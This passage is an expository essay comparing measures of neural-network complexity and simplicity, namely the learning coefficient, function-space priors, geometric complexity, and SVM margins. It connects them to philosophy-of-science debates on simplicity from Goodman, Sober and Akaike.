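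An explanation based on compressibility also has to assume that real problems have structure. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learning algorithm beats another on average over all possible labellings. Most labellings have no structure to exploit, since fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more in any given programming language. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems come from the structured minority and that neural networks are biased towards it.

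This can be only roughly right. A one-line program can compute parity, but parity is very hard for a fully connected network in the kernel regime to learn, so such a network does not favour functions simply because short programs compute them.

### The learning coefficient as the right measure

In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden argue for the learning coefficient λ and against flatness. Researchers usually use the Hessian to approximate the volume of low-loss weights around a solution. In directions where the curvature is zero, they add a small constant to keep the volume finite. Hoogland and van Wingerden object that this still ignores how the loss behaves in those directions.

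They also value λ because it comes from a theorem about Bayesian learning, whereas they regard other measures as ad hoc.

The Hessian still constrains λ. If *r* of its *d* eigenvalues are non-zero, λ is at least *r*/2. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a forum post, offers a proof of an upper bound. Near a minimum of the loss, the loss rises no faster than a fourth power in the remaining directions, so each of them adds at most 1/4 and λ is at most *r*/2 + (*d* − *r*)/4. The two quantities can still differ widely within these bounds. With a million weights and 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, λ could be anywhere between 5,000 and 252,500.

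The connection with description length is closer. Hoogland and van Wingerden noted that extending minimum description length to singular models was an open problem, and that Watanabe's formula was "not quite the same". Urdshals and colleagues have since provided such an extension with a two-part code, which strengthens the case for unifying these two measures.

The best objection is Skalse's polynomial example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, which shows that a function with a low λ need not be simple. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied that λ was never meant to measure simplicity in that sense. It measures how much information it takes to represent a distribution with the weights of a particular model, while Kolmogorov complexity measures how much it takes to specify the distribution on a universal computer. This answers the charge that the theory is mistaken,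 but it also means the two measures are different quantities. Whether they agree for neural networks depends on the architecture.

### The probability of a function under random weights

Skalse prefers an explanation that starts from functions. According to Skalse, a network with randomly drawn weights computes a particular function with a probability of very roughly 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the function's complexity, and ordinary training resembles drawing random weights until they fit the data. If both claims are true, training usually finds a simple function that fits.

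This probability is an attractive candidate for a common quantity. It adds up the volume of all the weight settings that compute the function, so rescaling one solution doesn't change it. A flat basin or one with a low λ tends to contribute more volume, and the negative logarithm of the probability is a description length.

Valle-Pérez and Louis base their function-space bound on the same idea. They list seven requirements for a theory of generalization. Its predictions should track the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the optimizer. They should also be close to the true error, require little computation and rest on a proof. Valle-Pérez and Louis judge that their bound meets the first three requirements and comes close enough to the true error. They consider the results on computation and proof promising but not conclusive, and the optimizer beyond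 the bound's scope. They prove that, if the error falls as a power of the sample size, no bound of this kind can improve on theirs by more than a constant factor for large training sets.

Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed the prior by increasing the spread of the random weights, which makes complex functions more probable. The trained networks then generalized worse on simple targets. The paper also explains why a prior probability of about 2^(−*K*) for each function works well. The number of functions of complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. The network can then find a simple function when one fits the data and a complex one when it is needed.

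These results leave open which complexity the networks prefer. Skalse points out that the results hold for many complexity measures, and guesses that fully connected networks favour functions that small logic circuits can compute. The function-space bound also can't distinguish between two networks with the same architecture and training data, whereas norms and sharpness are supposed to.

### Geometric complexity

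In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) propose *geometric complexity*, a measure of how strongly a network's logits respond to small changes in its input. It is the sum of the squared derivatives of every logit with respect to every input coordinate, averaged over the training inputs. For a linear function *Ax* + *b*, it equals the squared norm of *A*. The measure depends only on the function, so rescaling a network's layers without changing that function does not affect it.

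In experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, many common techniques lowered geometric complexity, including penalties on the parameter norm, the spectral norms and the slope of the loss. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also lowered it, and they raised test accuracy. When Dherin and colleagues widened the network, geometric complexity went through a double descent along with the test loss.

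They connect it to derivatives with respect to the weights through an inequality. At each input *x*,

‖∇ₓ*f*‖² ≤ ‖∇*_w* *f*‖²/(*T*₁² + … + *T_l*²),

where *T*₁ to *T_l* depend on the weights and activations of the *l* layers. The numerator is the squared Jacobian norm from the discussion of weight decay, which is tied to the Hessian trace and the tangent kernel's eigenvalues. The inequality therefore connects geometric complexity with both sharpness and the kernel eigenspectrum.

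The two-weight network *w*₁*w*₂*x* shows how weak this connection can be. At *x* = 1 the numerator is *w*₁² + *w*₂², and the denominator, without the bias terms that this network lacks, is 1/*w*₁² + 1/*w*₂². Both equal 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), while geometric complexity is 1 at both points. A penalty could thus lower the Hessian trace by a factor of 50 without changing geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues rule this out with the condition that the denominator must shrink more slowly than the numerator during training.

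The experiments show that different interventions have a common effect, but not that the norm and sharpness are equal or even have a common cause. Part of the effect may come from the scale of the logits. Doubling all the logits quadruples geometric complexity without changing any predicted class, so a penalty that keeps the logits small will lower it.

Mislabelling up to 25% of the training images lowered geometric complexity, although noisier labels should require a more complex function. This result is a problem for any complexity measure, but Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity when test accuracy was highest, and the networks may not yet have fitted the wrong labels. They suggest that geometric complexity is related to effective dimension and description length, but leave both relations for future work.

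### One classifier with two explanations

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to argue that the right explanation depends on the range of cases. Suppose there are *n* training examples, the inputs have *p* dimensions, and some plane through the origin labels every possible input correctly.

If the number of examples, *n*, is much larger than the number of dimensions, *p*, then the number of dimensions explains the low error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *any* plane that separates the training data has an error of at most about *p*/*n*. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples, that is 0.1%. This bound doesn't depend on the support vector machine having chosen the shortest vector that meets the threshold of 1 on every training example.

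Suppose someone represents the same inputs in more and more dimensions and the error stays low. With a million dimensions and 10,000 examples, *p*/*n* is 100, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. But the margin may still explain the low error. Suppose a vector *w*\* clears the threshold on every possible input, and no input is longer than ρ. The support vector machine could have chosen *w*\*, so the vector it did choose is no longer than *w*\*. This limits the expected error to about (ρ‖*w*\*‖)²/*n*, whatever the number of dimensions. (Dziugaite and colleagues leave out the square, which makes the limit too strong.) If ρ‖*w*\*‖ is 10, the limit is 1%.

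Nobody knows *w*\*, so one can replace its norm with the norm of the learned vector. This gives the bound that fails if someone changes the norm after training. The data and the training rule produce both the norm and the low error, so the norm predicts the error without causing it.

The example shows that the three claims are distinct. Dimension and margin play the same role in different ranges, although neither is a function of the other. Norm and error are related because they have a common cause. In deep networks, the parameter norm or sharpness could likewise share a cause with the generalization gap, which would explain why their correlations with the gap change when the training changes.

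Defenders of a single quantity can reasonably reply that dimension and margin both set upper limits on one capacity, the largest number of points that vectors no longer than *w*\* can label in every possible way while clearing the threshold. This capacity is at most *p* and at most (ρ‖*w*\*‖)², and the smaller limit is the informative one. If ρ‖*w*\*‖ = 10, the capacity is at most 10 in ten dimensions and at most 100 in a million. But it is a property of a class of predictors, and calculating it requires knowing ‖*w*\*‖. Using it would unify the explanations but would not make the measurable quantities equal.

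### Simplicity in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science disagree about whether simplicity is one property. In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Alan Baker distinguishes elegance (having few and concise principles) from parsimony (postulating few things). The two can conflict. For example, postulating Neptune added a planet but let astronomers keep the laws of motion unchanged.

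Similarly, Wilson reports that larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones, so they have more weights but a shorter description. This is a reason to treat the number of weights and description length as separate measures. It doesn't show that all six measures differ, and the analogy is loose, because a weight is not something postulated to exist in the world.

Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that simplicity depends on language. He called something "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but if "grue" were the basic word, the definition of "green" would have to mention the date.

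Each of the six measures depends on a comparable choice. Description length needs a code, effective dimension needs a prior or a ridge, and λ needs an architecture. The parameter norm and raw sharpness depend on how one writes down the weights, and the kernel eigenspectrum depends on the kernel and the distribution of inputs. Goodman's argument therefore counts against any claim that one of these measures captures simplicity without further assumptions. Researchers can still compare two networks once they fix the choice, and the measures may still agree.

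In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why families of curves with fewer adjustable parameters can predict better. In a regular model trained on *n* examples, each parameter lowers the expected training loss by about 1/(2*n*) by fitting noise, and raises the expected test loss by the same amount. With 100 examples, a ten-parameter curve's training loss must therefore be more than 0.08 nats per example lower than a straight line's before one should expect the curve to predict better.

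Akaike's theorem supports measures that count parameters. The effective dimension replaces the parameter count in ridge regression, and twice the singular fluctuation replaces it in Watanabe's theory of singular models. Akaike's theorem gives no comparable support to λ in singular models, or to description length or sharpness. It also concerns families of curves, so it gives no basis for calling one curve in a family simpler than another.

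Sober argues in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) that no single justification covers every preference for simplicity. Sometimes the simpler hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. If two students hand in identical essays, one shared source makes the match much more likely than independent work does. But a simpler family of curves usually fits the data worse than a more complex one, and is preferred because the complex family's better fit partly reflects noise.

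Bayesian code length and effective dimension have different justifications. Code length measures how probable a model made the data, while effective dimension corrects the training loss for overfitting. They are still closely related mathematically in the regression problem, where the effective dimension is twice the slope of one term of the code length.

Sterkenburg, in separate work on learning theory and Occam's razor, defends a limited justification for simplicity. A simpler class of functions comes with a better guarantee that the chosen predictor will be nearly as good as the best in the class. That best predictor may still be poor, so one also needs a reason to think the class suits the problem. This argument applies to a norm when the norm defines a class in advance, but not to the sharpness or λ of a single trained network. Wilson's compressibility bound applies to individual functions,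 but it is informative only if the prior, chosen before seeing the data, gives enough probability to a function that fits.
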